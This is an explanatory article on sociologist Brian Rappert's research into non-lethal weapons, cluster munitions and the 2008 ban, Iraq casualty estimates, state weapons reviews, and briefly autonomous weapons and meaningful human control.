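# Brian Rappert on disarmament, dual-use research and autonomous weapons

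## Who Brian Rappert is, and his early work on non-lethal weapons

Brian Rappert is a sociologist of science at the University of Exeter in England. He studies how governments, scientists, police forces and campaigners decide which weapons, and which kinds of research, are acceptable. Since the late 1990s he has written about electroshock weapons and chemical sprays, cluster munitions (bombs and shells that scatter many small explosives), states' legal checks on new weapons, and biological research that could be used to cause harm. Autonomous weapons, which use sensor data to select and attack targets without a person choosing each one, are only a small part of this work.

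Brian Rappert was at the University of York before he joined the University of Exeter in 2003. His Exeter staff page, *Professor Brian Rappert*, listed him as a professor of sociology in April 2024. His field is science and technology studies, which examines how people produce and dispute technical knowledge. The Ministry of Defence has funded his work on biological security, the Open Society Foundations a project on monitoring deaths at the hands of police, and the Wellcome Trust a project on research ethics. From 1997 he sat on an Amnesty International working group that campaigned against arms exports to abusive governments. Landmine Action, a British campaign group, published his 2005 report on cluster munitions. His later work includes studies of digital forensics in policing and a 2022 book on stage magic, *Performing Deception*.

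### The law behind the arguments

International humanitarian law limits how wars are fought, including which weapons armies may use and how. Rappert, Moyes and colleagues (2012), in *The roles of civil society in the development of standards*, describe it as a balance between military necessity and "humanity". Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions, turns that balance into rules. Article 35 forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, even to soldiers. Article 51 forbids indiscriminate attacks and sets out the rule of proportionality, under which the civilian harm expected from an attack must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

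None of these rules sets a numerical threshold. To judge proportionality, a commander must weigh two quite different kinds of forecast against each other. Rappert and colleagues leave open whether such a framework can limit the harm weapons do.

Police weapons sit largely outside it. The UN's Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms ask governments to evaluate and control non-lethal weapons carefully, but give little idea of what that means in practice. No binding international rule requires a state to review a weapon before its police carry it, as Dymond and Rappert (2015), in *The Case of ‘Less Lethal’ Weapons*, point out. (Abi Dymond is an Exeter criminologist whose doctorate Rappert helped supervise.)

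### What the name does

Non-lethal weapons, such as tear gas and electroshock devices, are meant to stop or subdue people without killing them. Many writers prefer the term "less lethal" because these weapons sometimes kill. According to Dymond and Rappert, police and military enthusiasts were promoting "non-lethal weapons" as an umbrella term by the mid-1990s to help win funding for their development.

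In *Non-lethal Weapons as Legitimising Forces?* (2003), Rappert challenged the idea that non-lethal weapons can make the use of force legitimate. His argument, which also runs through his articles, is roughly that when a police force under criticism for killing people adopts a weapon whose name suggests restraint, people take the choice as a sign of good intentions. They then compare the weapon with a gun, which makes it look mild. But officers also use it where nobody would have fired a gun, so force can come to seem appropriate in more situations, even while each use looks gentler than a shooting.

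One of his examples is a sales pitch from A.L.S. Technologies, an American firm that sold a shotgun round that struck without penetrating. Its founder explained that a householder who fired it could say "I've given it every chance". The next round would be an ordinary lethal one, which the first shot would help to excuse.

### Electroshock weapons and who vouches for them

A Taser fires probes on wires to pass a current through the body, while a stun gun delivers the current by direct contact. In *Moralizing Violence*, an article he drafted in 2001 and published in 2004, Rappert set out what manufacturers, police officers, doctors and human rights groups claimed about these devices and asked how they knew.

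The makers of these weapons made sweeping claims. The president of the company that became TASER International compared gun violence to a cancer and non-lethal weapons to chemotherapy, and promised that with them "no one dies". This had little official backing. In 1976 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission had judged a 5-watt Taser relatively non-lethal for "normal and healthy persons". By 2001 the company was conceding that its existing devices failed in 15 to 33 percent of cases, and was selling a 26-watt model that it called 99 percent effective. Rappert noticed that the new model was described as very different from the old one when the subject was stopping power, but as much the same when the subject was safety.

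Doctors disagreed about whether the Taser contributed to deaths after police had used one. Kornblum and Reddy, writing in 1991, were among those who blamed drugs or other weapons and never the Taser itself. Allen, a forensic pathologist who had worked on such cases in Los Angeles, replied that drug use or heart disease had quite likely made the shock more dangerous. He also described an autopsy at which six senior law enforcement agents pressed him to find that the person had drowned in a few inches of water. His account alone can't establish what caused any of the deaths, but it is a reason to ask how a cause of death came to be recorded before counting it as evidence.

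The next case is more damaging, I think it fair to say of the evidence at the time, because nobody in it behaved badly.

TASER International commissioned a medical review from two hospital consultants, Bleetman and Steyn, before a British police force tried out the new model. They found published tests on pigs that suggested a particular danger to people with pacemakers. The company's own consultant told them that he had not been able to reproduce the result. Bleetman and Steyn wrote that they could not settle the matter and called the risk "quite small". Bleetman told Rappert that he was not an expert on the question and had not known how to treat the competing claims.

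Dymond and Rappert later cited a 2011 analysis by Azadani and colleagues, who found that studies funded by Taser were nearly 18 times more likely to call the device safe than studies without such ties. Other researchers responded in the same journal to the analysis, and the figure cannot show which studies were wrong.

In Britain, DOMILL (2007), the committee that advised the government on the medical effects of these weapons, based its view of wider Taser use on evidence from Dstl, the government's defence laboratory. The manufacturer did not fund this evidence, but the government still had an interest in the result. Rappert had already found gaps in official testing when he studied CS spray, an irritant that police in England and Wales adopted in the 1990s. Officials compared its scrutiny to that of a pharmaceutical drug, but they based their assurances on separate tests of the chemical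 and its solvent, never on tests of the spray itself.

### The Maricopa County jails

Rappert's most detailed case is that of the jails in Maricopa County, Arizona, where Sheriff Joe Arpaio began issuing stun guns and pepper spray to every detention officer in 1994. Officers could use them early, even on inmates who resisted only passively.

Criminologists at Arizona State University evaluated the scheme and reported that officers had gradually come to value the weapons. Rappert re-examined their figures and found that 83.1 percent of officers believed at the start that the weapons would reduce injuries to staff. The share stayed at about that level throughout, so experience seems to have changed few minds. The criminologists collected little information on actual injuries. Because inmates' complaints had not risen, they also inferred that officers were not abusing the weapons. But inmates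 at the central intake facility had filed only one complaint between 1993 and 1996, despite numerous injuries and allegations of abuse made through other channels.

Rappert then used a freedom of information request to obtain the report of Eugene Miller, who had investigated the jails for the US Department of Justice. Miller found a pattern of excessive force. Many officers were young and inexperienced, the jails were short of staff, and officers used stun guns to make up for the shortage. The sheriff's office disputed his claims and said that the weapons were reducing injuries. A second investigator, George Sullivan, also found that force was often unnecessary and unprovoked. The jails eventually changed their rules so that neither passive nor active resistance justified using a stun gun.

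The case supports Rappert's view that a weapon's effects depend on who uses it, on whom and under what rules. It also led him to criticise a proposal from his own side, Amnesty's call for governments to suspend the use and trade of electroshock weapons until an independent inquiry had established their effects. Rappert doubted that any inquiry could give a general answer, since the effects vary with clothing, skin moisture, the length of the shock and where the probes land. Moreover, the police and the manufacturers held most of the information.

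Rappert proposed asking whether anyone was in a position to know that the weapon worked as advertised. This meant asking whether the medical testing had been sound, whether officers followed their training, whether anyone recorded each use, and whether inmates could complain safely. This approach moves the burden of proof towards those who deploy the weapon. Rappert acknowledged that it also makes the analysis less straightforward and yields no verdict that applies everywhere, so a police chief deciding whether to buy Tasers might reasonably want more guidance.

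### Do they replace deadlier force?

Supporters reply that the fair comparison is with whatever the officer would otherwise have done. Darren Laur, a police sergeant in Victoria, Canada, reported on fourteen suicidal or violent people whom officers had subdued with Tasers, often just by showing the weapon and giving a warning. He rated the medical risk well below that of batons, bare hands or bullets. In *Policing & the use of force*, Rappert (2007) remained sceptical of such claims but did not dismiss them completely. He objected that most of Laur's cases were stand-offs, where a Taser is easiest to use.

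The reply holds only if officers use the Taser where they would otherwise have used something worse. British policy soon made that less certain. DOMILL's *Statement on a review of the first year of operational use* (2008) describes a trial in ten police forces, begun in September 2007, that extended Taser use to incidents for which nobody had authorised firearms. At those incidents the Taser might replace a baton, a struggle or talking, but it would seldom replace a police gun.

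The police had few records that could show what Taser had replaced. In *Policing Science* (2014), Dymond and Rappert pointed out that officers had to fill in a seven-page form after using a Taser but none after using a baton or irritant spray. The form had no space for the officer's own injuries. In the University of Exeter's press release about the article, *Exploring the impact of TASERs in the UK*, former chief constable Peter Neyroud defended the police, saying they had introduced Taser carefully and on the best available research. He may be right, but without earlier figures on injuries it is hard to tell what difference the weapon made.

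Since 2017 officers in England and Wales have had to report every use of force. The University of Exeter's *Shaping guidance, training and transparency around police use of force*, a document written to demonstrate the university's influence, credits Dymond with a central part in this change and cites her work with Rappert as one of its foundations. She and colleagues then analysed more than 45,000 incidents from 16 forces. Police were more likely to draw weapons, including Tasers, rather than use only handcuffs when they perceived the person as Black than when they perceived the person as white. Such records show how officers use force and on whom, but not what the same officers would have done without a Taser, so the claim of replacement is plausible for some stand-offs but unproven for British policing as a whole.

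### Should a rule judge the design or the use?

Rappert widened the inquiry to weapons in general in an article, *Prohibitions, Weapons and Controversy* (2005), and a book, *Controlling the Weapons of War* (2006). A government should regulate conduct if the harm lies in how people use a weapon, but ban the weapon if the harm lies in the weapon itself. Defenders of a weapon tend to locate the harm in its use and compare the weapon to a kitchen knife, which is harmless in the right hands. Biological weapons are the clearest case of harm lying in the weapon itself, since most governments now reject them however carefully someone might use them.

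The book opens with a much simpler object, the leg-iron. In *The Chains that Bind?*, Rappert (2006) follows British attempts to stop the export of leg-irons, which Amnesty had linked to torture. The government banned the trade in 1984. In 1991 human rights workers found a brochure for leg cuffs made in Birmingham, and it emerged that officials had been licensing "oversized handcuffs" and linking chains as separate items. The government then defined a handcuff as two cuffs and a chain with a total length of no more than 240 millimetres. Journalists kept finding British-made leg-irons on sale in the United States. In 2000 the government also began requiring an export licence for cuffs with an internal diameter above 52 millimetres. Two years later a Birmingham newspaper compared a pair of leg cuffs bought in America with a pair of large English handcuffs and found that only the chain was different.

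A ban on a design therefore gives people a reason to take the design apart. Regulating use is also difficult. American agencies permit leg restraints and issue guidelines on how to apply them, but this works only if someone can see what happens in the cells, and Maricopa County shows how hard that is. In 2003, a British member of parliament asked what assurances the government had obtained that one foreign buyer would not use its oversized handcuffs as leg-irons. The official replied that "we did not seek assurances".

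Rappert concludes that no definition will settle the matter, because people interpret and renegotiate even the plainest categories. He also notes that the newspaper stories behind these reforms all drew largely on the work of one small research organisation with insecure funding. If it had shut down, the rules might well have looked adequate. The bans were still useful, because each revision closed a route that exporters had been able to use.

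Dymond and Rappert also question the choice between design and use, because weapons and their users change each other. The red laser dot on a Taser began as an aid to aiming. Police officers told Dymond that they valued it as a deterrent, since people can see it on their own bodies. A reviewer who had studied only the device, or only the officers' original intentions, could easily have missed this.

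Campaigning for any ban also carries a risk. Rappert and colleagues wrote in 2012 that calling some ways of injuring people illegitimate affirms that others are legitimate. A campaign against one weapon may therefore lend approval to the weapons it leaves alone, or even to the wider pattern of violence. Rappert and his colleagues think the risk is real and offer no simple way to avoid it, but they still argue for stronger controls. The leg-iron rules are a small example. When the British government renewed its ban in 1997, it condemned leg-irons, gang-chains and shackles, and in the same sentence exempted "normal handcuffs".

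## Cluster munitions, civilian deaths in Iraq and the 2008 ban

Rappert had asked whether anyone was in a position to know that a Taser worked as advertised. He then asked the British government much the same question, first about cluster munitions and later about how many Iraqis had died in the war.

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters submunitions over an area of several hundred to many thousand square metres. The explosions hit civilians in that area as readily as soldiers. Some submunitions fail to explode and can kill a farmer or a child who disturbs them years later. In a legal note, the United Nations treats this indiscriminate effect as the main objection to cluster munitions, since the wounds they inflict on soldiers differ little from those of other fragmentation weapons.

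### What British ministers knew

Rappert (2005), in *Out of balance*, used Hansard, the nearly verbatim record of the British parliament, to find out what ministers knew about this harm. He found more than 900 entries mentioning cluster bombs, munitions or weapons since January 1990, sorted them for duplicates and substance, and then analysed them for common themes. Britain was a good case to study because its aircraft had dropped 531 RBL755 cluster bombs on Yugoslavia in 1999. In Iraq in 2003, its forces dropped another 70 and fired about 2,000 artillery shells filled with submunitions, mainly around Basra.

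Geoff Hoon, the defence secretary, told the Commons in April 2003 that he was "confident that the right balance has been struck" between the risk to civilians and the protection of troops. Adam Ingram, the armed forces minister, argued that without cluster munitions the forces would need many more shells or bombs to cover the same area, which could put civilians in greater danger during an attack. That may well be true for some targets, but Rappert found no sign that the ministry had checked. When an MP asked in July 2003 what reviews the ministry had made of civilian casualties from unexploded submunitions in the Gulf, Kosovo and Afghanistan, Ingram replied that it had made none.

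The ministry also did not collect the figures needed for such a review. By May 2004 clearance teams had removed about 930,000 unexploded items from the British-run sector of Iraq. Around 5,800 were submunitions, but nobody had broken that number down by type or country of origin.

Ministers relied almost entirely on outside bodies for casualty figures, and not very consistently. In 2002 one minister cited a NATO count of 22 civilians killed by submunitions in Kosovo, while a later answer gave a UN figure of 54 deaths by the end of 2001. In June 2003 Iraq Body Count, a group that compiles reports of civilian deaths, estimated that British and American cluster munitions had killed at least 200 civilians in Iraq and possibly 372. That summer, officials said they had received "no proven reports of civilian casualties".

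The missing data also mattered legally. Under the British military manual, anyone judging an attack must consider its foreseeable effects. Christopher Greenwood, a British barrister, argued in 2002 that the danger from duds long after an attack depends on too many unknowns to be weighed in that judgement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) replied that extensive experience had made the danger foreseeable. Rappert pointed out the perverse result that a government can keep calling the danger unforeseeable if it never studies the aftermath.

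### The RBL755 and its failure rate

The RBL755 held 147 submunitions. Ministers usually said about 5 percent of them would fail. In 1999 George Robertson, then defence secretary, said the rate could be as low as 1 percent when pilots dropped the bomb from medium height. These figures came largely from manufacturers' tests.

Evidence from the field suggested a higher failure rate. In 1982 British aircraft had dropped 106 or 107 bombs of an earlier version, the BL755, in the Falklands, and teams later cleared 1,492 unexploded submunitions. That gives a failure rate of at least 9.5 percent, since some duds may not have been found. The Commons defence committee thought the rate in Kosovo was possibly between 8 and 12 percent. In March 2005 the government told a UN meeting that the RBL755's failure rate was "unacceptably high". It did not explain why it had changed its mind, and it kept the bomb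 in service.

Rappert identified four ways in which officials avoided questions. They disregarded some. When Ingram was asked in 2001 how cluster bombs had affected civilians in Kosovo, for example, he replied that the bombs had "performed reliably and within their specification". They downplayed the harm, for instance by calling the bombs anti-tank weapons. They deflected responsibility by suggesting that critics should do the detailed analysis. And they demanded strong proof of civilian deaths while accepting manufacturers' claims about reliability. In his fuller discussion, Rappert added a fifth way, answering questions about casualties by talking about British clearance work.

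Parliamentary answers are good evidence of what ministers were willing to say and where they contradicted one another. Ingram's admission is stronger evidence, because he had good reason to mention an assessment if one existed. The answers are much weaker evidence of how strikes were planned and carried out, since civil servants draft them to show policy in a good light, MPs choose the questions, and the government did not publish its legal reviews. Rappert concluded that officials had systematically deferred to military concerns. The record better supports the narrower finding that ministers claimed to have weighed civilian harm they had not measured, and it cannot show that any particular strike was disproportionate.

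In October 2006 Richard Moyes, who had edited Rappert's report at Landmine Action, used the Freedom of Information Act to ask the Ministry of Defence whether and how anyone had considered the risk from duds when judging the proportionality of BL755 attacks in Kosovo and Iraq. He printed the correspondence in *Explosive remnants of war (ERW) and proportionality assessments under International Humanitarian Law* (Moyes, 2007). After some general replies about the law, the ministry said that the risk had been considered but that it had no evidence of this. It explained that its software could not estimate collateral damage for the BL755, so the forces could not use the bomb on pre-planned targets and its use was a matter of military judgement. The ministry also said that guidance existed but was secret.

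This is hard to reconcile with a minister's statement in 2000 that Harriers had dropped RBL755s on fixed targets that a NATO command centre had selected in Yugoslavia. Secrecy about the targeting left outsiders with only the ministry's word to rely on, although some secrecy is reasonable.

### The route to a ban

Rappert did not call for a ban in *Out of balance*. Landmine Action wanted a moratorium while states examined the problem, preferably under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a 1980 UN treaty under which states discuss limits on particular weapons and decide by consensus. Rappert doubted that it would make much progress and warned that time was running out.

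In *Unacceptable Harm*, a history of the ban based partly on more than 90 interviews, Borrie (2009) calls the report a significant contribution to the campaign. *The Independent* gave it a full front page, and the medical journal *The Lancet* expressed astonishment that the government could accept such a lack of evidence. The report met "stony silence" at the CCW, but Rappert, Moyes and Thomas Nash, coordinator of the Cluster Munition Coalition of campaign groups, felt they were starting to shift the burden of proof onto the governments that owned the weapons.

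Borrie describes himself as a relative insider, and Norway, which led the push for a ban, paid for his book. He is a good source on how campaigners saw the report, but he offers less evidence that it changed any government's mind. Israel's heavy use of cluster munitions in southern Lebanon in 2006 and the CCW's failure that November to agree to negotiate on them probably mattered more.

Norway then started separate talks, known as the Oslo Process. In February 2007, 46 states agreed to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008 banning cluster munitions that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians". Conferences followed in Lima, Vienna and Wellington. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin.

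### Making states argue for exceptions

Rappert and Moyes argued in 2009 that the new treaty set its most important precedent in how its negotiators handled the burden of proof. International humanitarian law normally treats a weapon as lawful and leaves commanders to weigh each attack. Anyone who wants to ban a whole category must therefore show that civilian harm outweighs military advantage across many models and many situations. This is very hard, especially when the governments using the weapons do not collect the data.

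The Oslo Process reversed the order by starting with a broad ban and then considering exceptions. The draft for the Vienna conference in December 2007 banned any munition designed to release explosive submunitions. The definition was followed by the words "It does not mean the following" and three blank entries, (a), (b) and (c). A government that wanted to keep a weapon had to argue for adding it as an exception.

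Nash and Moyes had lobbied for this structure, so in the 2009 argument participants are partly describing their own success. Borrie's history still supports the argument. France, Britain and other states that hoped to keep some of their cluster munitions had expected the talks to separate acceptable models from unacceptable ones. Nash had warned that this split would allow weapons such as the M85, an Israeli submunition.

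### The M85 study

The M85 submunition was supposed to be safer than others because it had a self-destruct mechanism meant to set it off if it failed to explode on landing. Several manufacturers and governments claimed failure rates below 1 or 2 percent for submunitions of this type. Britain used the M85 in Iraq in 2003, and Israel used it in Lebanon in 2006.

King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, examined places in southern Lebanon where M85 submunitions had landed. At the three sites with enough data for firm conclusions, 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 percent of the submunitions had failed, and the researchers put the general failure rate at around 10 percent. They left out cases in which a whole container had not opened properly, which would have raised the rate.

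The researchers also explained that tests had been so misleading because testers fired onto hard ground, where the impact fuze usually works, and so hardly tested the self-destruct mechanism. They also traced the causes of the failures. When a stronger firing charge made the submunitions spin faster, more of them failed, apparently because the spin broke components. Others were damaged as they left the shell or by nearby explosions. In many of these, the self-destruct mechanism could not work either, because the submunition had never armed.

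The study covered only three sites, Norway's foreign ministry funded it, and Moyes edited it. But one author was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, and Norway had M85s in its own stockpile. The M85 failed less often than older American types, but the three results would have to be too high by a factor of about ten for the claimed 1 percent failure rate to be correct. Borrie suggests that no other study had as much immediate impact on the Oslo Process.

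### What the treaty bans and what it exempts

The final treaty defines a cluster munition as a conventional munition designed to scatter explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. It leaves out munitions that dispense flares, smoke or chaff, those made only for air defence, and those designed to produce electrical or electronic effects. It also exempts a weapon that meets all five of these conditions:

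- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism.
- Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

The M85 clearly fails this test, since submunitions of its class weigh around 300 grams and do not detect targets. Artillery shells such as BONUS and SMArt 155, which each release two sensor-guided submunitions, pass it.

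In a later article Rappert and Moyes acknowledged that negotiators had chosen the limits of ten submunitions and 4 kilograms pragmatically, with current and near-future technology in mind, rather than from evidence of harm. The burden of proof therefore shifted only partly, because states had to argue for an exception but did not have to show from combat experience that the exempted weapons were safe. The treaty also leaves unclear who must produce the evidence if a weapon meets all five conditions and still harms civilians indiscriminately. Rappert and Moyes suggested ruling out borderline weapons until there was reasonable evidence in their favour, and reviewing any permitted weapon after its use in combat.

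### Other weapons, and the states outside

Rappert had warned that banning one weapon can make others seem acceptable, and the 2008 treaty does not cover ordinary shells and bombs. Such weapons caused extensive civilian deaths in Gaza and Sri Lanka in 2009. Rappert and Moyes hoped to use the treaty as a precedent against them. They reasoned that if scattering explosive force across an area is unacceptable, governments should have to justify using any explosive weapon in a town. In 2022 more than 80 states endorsed a non-binding political declaration on the use of explosive weapons in populated areas.

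Ministers had also warned that the alternatives to cluster munitions might do more harm, but single warheads would leave far fewer duds at the same failure rate. In *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), Norwegian People's Aid compared two versions of an American missile, assuming that 10 percent of the warheads or submunitions failed in each. Five hundred missiles with single warheads would leave 50 duds, and 500 with 950 submunitions each would leave 47,500. The comparison does not show which version would kill more civilians during the attack.

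A more serious weakness is that major military powers, including the United States, Russia and China, have never joined. The Heritage Foundation, in *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions*, cited the weapons' continuing military utility. The United States was then seeking a weaker agreement through the CCW, but those talks failed in 2011.

Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, Russia more heavily, according to IALANA (2023), an international association of lawyers against nuclear arms. In July 2023 the United States announced that it would send some to Ukraine. Norwegian People's Aid estimated from its own clearance work that at least 20 percent of the M42 and M46 submunitions used in American shells would fail (*NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*).

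Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 that it would leave the treaty, and it left in March 2025. Norwegian People's Aid reissued the M85 study that September to dispute claims that newer technology had largely solved the humanitarian problem. The organization knew of no new cluster munition that would change the study's main conclusions.

The treaty has had its clearest effect on states that joined. Borrie records that France, for instance, withdrew its own cluster shell from service and promised to destroy its stocks. Human Rights Watch, in *Cluster Munitions* (2026), counted 124 member countries but reported a rise in civilian deaths and injuries.

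The treaty's members held their third review conference that September in Laos, one of the countries most affected by cluster munitions. In *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026), Agence Kampuchea Presse quoted a Cambodian official as saying that the conference condemned any use by any party. The official, whose country is one side in the conflict, also said that Thai forces had fired 6 to 7 million submunitions, including M85s, onto Cambodian territory.

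### Counting the Iraqi dead

In 2012 Rappert extended his analysis from cluster munitions to the Iraq War as a whole. His article "States of Ignorance" and his book *How to Look Good in a War* both examine how the British government handled estimates of how many Iraqis had died since the 2003 invasion.

The estimates differed partly because they counted different things. Iraq Body Count adds up civilians whose violent deaths appear in press reports and other records, so it misses unrecorded deaths. In October 2006 its total was still below 50,000. In household surveys, researchers ask a sample of families who has died and scale up the answers. In *The Lancet* in 2004, Les Roberts and colleagues estimated 98,000 deaths beyond what the pre-war death rate would have produced. Their estimate included fighters and deaths from any cause, and its margin of error ran from 8,000 to 194,000.

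Gilbert Burnham and colleagues repeated the survey in 2006 and estimated about 655,000 excess deaths, some 601,000 of them violent. The Iraqi government and the World Health Organization used a much larger sample for the Iraq Family Health Survey. They estimated 151,000 violent deaths up to June 2006, about a quarter of Burnham's figure for nearly the same period.

The British government declined to produce its own estimate. In November 2004 Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, said that conditions in Iraq made a reliable count impossible, and the government preferred the Iraqi health ministry's hospital figures. Rappert had reported in 2005 that Ingram gave similar reasons for not counting cluster munition injuries. British forces had no information on people they had not treated, and often could not tell what had caused a shrapnel wound. These difficulties were real, but they were a stronger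 reason to publish a range than to withhold an estimate altogether.

When Burnham's estimate appeared, the prime minister's spokesman dismissed it as an extrapolation from an unrepresentative sample. Documents released in 2007 showed that the defence ministry's chief scientific adviser, Roy Anderson, had privately called the study's design robust. The estimate may still have been much too high, as the larger survey suggests, and an American association of pollsters later criticised Burnham for refusing to disclose details of his methods. Officials may therefore have been right to doubt the number, but they told the public less about the method's quality than their own adviser had told them.

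Rappert was more interested in how officials handled the uncertainty than in which total was correct. One theme of *How to Look Good in a War* is that a government can obscure a subject by releasing information as well as by withholding it. For example, the hospital figures gave ministers an official number to cite but left out people who died without reaching a hospital.

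## Reviewing new weapons, and the case of autonomous weapons

The British government would not estimate how many Iraqis had died, so outsiders did the counting. In the *International Review of the Red Cross*, Rappert, Richard Moyes, Thomas Nash and Anna Crowe, a former New Zealand government lawyer, asked how far campaign groups can do this kind of work, and how well states check new weapons themselves. The article is dated 2012 but appeared online in April 2013. Moyes and Nash were by then running Article 36, a British campaign group named after the legal rule on weapons reviews, so they had a stake in the conclusion that such reviews deserve more attention.

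### Five roles for civil society

The authors use "civil society" mainly to mean non-governmental organisations. They describe five roles: gathering information, analysing it, framing the problem, redefining the terms of debate, and communicating on behalf of the people affected.

The information is often basic. NATO at first denied that its 2011 bombing of Libya had killed anyone it should not have, and groups that monitored press reports supplied provisional casualty figures by type of weapon. Campaigners' figures can also be unreliable. The once prominent claim that 110 million landmines lay in the ground came from extrapolating limited data.

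Someone then has to interpret the figures, and the law gives limited help because officials and legal scholars disagree about what counts as military advantage or incidental loss of life. People also make assumptions about which injuries matter. A weapon that blasts flesh off its victims causes little controversy, because explosives ordinarily do that. White phosphorus can attract far more attention even where ordinary weapons kill many more civilians. Rappert and colleagues think analysis helps most when it answers a question that negotiators already face, as the M85 study did.

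Framing means setting out what is wrong with a weapon, what should happen and who should act. Frames change over time. In the 1970s critics objected to the wounds caused by cluster munition fragments, but that complaint barely featured in the 2008 ban. Campaigners also have to show that the technology itself causes the harm. With drones, for example, the objection may really be to the attacks that drones make easier.

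Redefining is more ambitious because it changes how people judge weapons in general. For example, some researchers treat armed violence as a public health problem, and the cluster munitions talks required states to argue for exceptions. But many participants may not have noticed that the burden of proof had moved, so they may not repeat the arrangement elsewhere.

Communication matters because armies usually expect to use their weapons among foreigners, who have little influence over the government that bought the weapons. Campaigners can speak for those people, but often without a clear mandate. Survivors of cluster munitions campaigned actively for the ban, but the authors warn that organisations can turn victims into figureheads or leave out parts of their experiences to fit the political debate.

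Campaigners do all this with far less money than governments and companies spend on developing weapons. The authors also worry that the publicity new technologies attract will draw attention and funds away from weapons that already kill many civilians.

### How states review their own weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the Protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The rule prescribes no method, sets up no international oversight and does not oblige a state to publish anything. The lawyer Antonio Cassese pointed out in 1979 that other states therefore cannot verify compliance.

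Rappert and colleagues found only seven states with formal procedures that outsiders could read about: Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States, which reviews its weapons although it has never joined the Protocol. They thought Denmark, France and Germany also had formal procedures, and another thirteen states had indicated that they might have some process. A few states seemed to rely on reviews by larger military powers.

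The number of states with publicly described procedures had grown a little by 2017. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*, used governments' answers to a questionnaire to describe procedures in nine countries. Their list added Germany, New Zealand and Switzerland to the earlier seven but did not include Australia, so the two lists together contain ten countries. According to The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019), many countries acknowledge a shared interest in assessing new weapons, but less is known about how they carry out the reviews. None of the Protocol's more than 170 parties has to report its reviews, so any current total would be an estimate.

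Rappert and colleagues also criticised the reviews that do take place, which they considered too narrow in four respects:

- Reviewers mainly check whether a weapon falls under an existing ban, and give less weight to general rules that are harder to interpret.
- They look at the physical weapon in its normal or intended use, although the rule also covers "means or methods of warfare".
- Some states leave the decision to military lawyers or other officials, who need not consult outside experts.
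- Most states do not review a weapon again in the light of what it has done in battle.

The disputed failure rate of Britain's RBL755 cluster bomb shows why a second look matters.

Reviewers may also have to weigh unequal evidence. By the time lawyers examine a weapon, the state may have spent heavily on it, and its supporters can describe the military advantages with confidence, while clear evidence of long-term harm may not exist yet. The authors suspect that reviewers then demand less proof of the advantages than of the harm.

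They knew of few if any cases in which a state had found a weapon problematic and then promoted an international rule against it, and of few states that had reopened a review after evidence of harm. Secrecy makes this hard to interpret, because a review that stopped a weapon at the design stage would leave no public trace. Reviews may therefore achieve more than the article suggests, but outsiders have no good way to find out.

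### Collingridge's dilemma and the comparison with drugs

Reviewing a weapon early is attractive because changes still cost little. David Collingridge described the drawback in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Before a technology has spread, a government can restrict it fairly easily but has little evidence of harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is clear, the government has paid for the technology, people have built routines and careers around it, and controlling it has become expensive and difficult.

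Collingridge recommended staying flexible, so that people can change course as they learn, rather than the usual response of trying to forecast better. For weapons, Rappert and colleagues think this requires being open to scrutiny, continually reviewing operational use and sharing experience.

They found a possible model in medicine. After CS smoke was widely used in Northern Ireland in the late 1960s, a British government committee under Harold Himsworth recommended that officials approve such chemicals more as they would a drug than as a weapon. As the authors read it, the state would test a weapon before deployment in a way that outsiders could scrutinise, and would publish its evidence and criteria. It would then monitor the weapon in use, much as regulators track adverse reactions to a medicine.

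The comparison with medicines has limits. Doctors give a drug to help the person who takes it, while armies buy weapons to injure people, so a regulator cannot weigh benefit and harm to the same person. Tests also reproduce the conditions of war poorly, as the M85 showed. Moyes and Nash (2012) also pointed out that governments worry about the side effects of medicines on their own citizens but expect a weapon's victims to be in other countries.

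Monitoring after use is probably the part of weapons review that applies best to autonomous weapons, because it relies on records instead of predictions. It still requires a government that wants to know what those records show.

### Three objections to autonomous weapons

Rappert has published little on autonomous weapons. The 2012 article covers them in one bullet point, in a list of ways campaigners might frame new technologies. The authors suggest three possible objections. The weapons may be prone to killing the wrong people, since sensors and algorithms decide when to attack. There may be too little human accountability for what the weapons do. They may also go against the assumption that people control lethal decisions.

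The article does not develop these objections, which call for different answers. Better sensors and software might one day make an autonomous weapon more accurate than a soldier, which would address the worry that it would attack the wrong people. A rule that made a commander answerable for every attack would partly address the worry about accountability. Neither change would satisfy someone who thinks that a machine should not make the decision at all.

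Campaigners need evidence to support the worry about accuracy, and there is very little about a new weapon. Information about civilian harm helped bring about the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, but only after armies had used both weapons extensively and hurt many civilians. Waiting for the same kind of evidence about autonomous weapons would mean accepting civilian casualties from them first.

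Rappert and colleagues therefore suggest looking for other kinds of information. For example, when there was little data on the harm done by sensor-fuzed munitions, campaign groups asked for technical details of the weapons. An objection can also rest on how a weapon works. States banned blinding laser weapons under the CCW in 1995 without waiting for a long record of use in war.

Evidence from the battlefield may be starting to appear. According to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), armed drones that can strike targets independently have already been used in a few conflict zones, though not widely. Investigators may find it hard to tell from the damage whether a person or a program chose the target, while the army that launched the drone is much better placed to know. Rappert met the same difficulty with Tasers and cluster munitions.

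### Meaningful human control

In May 2012 Rappert's co-authors Moyes and Nash went further than the joint article, calling on civil society to promote an international ban on fully autonomous weapons and a better system for reviewing new weapons. Neither their call nor the joint article used the phrase "meaningful human control", which writers on the subject usually trace to a paper on British policy that the organisation Article 36 published in April 2013.

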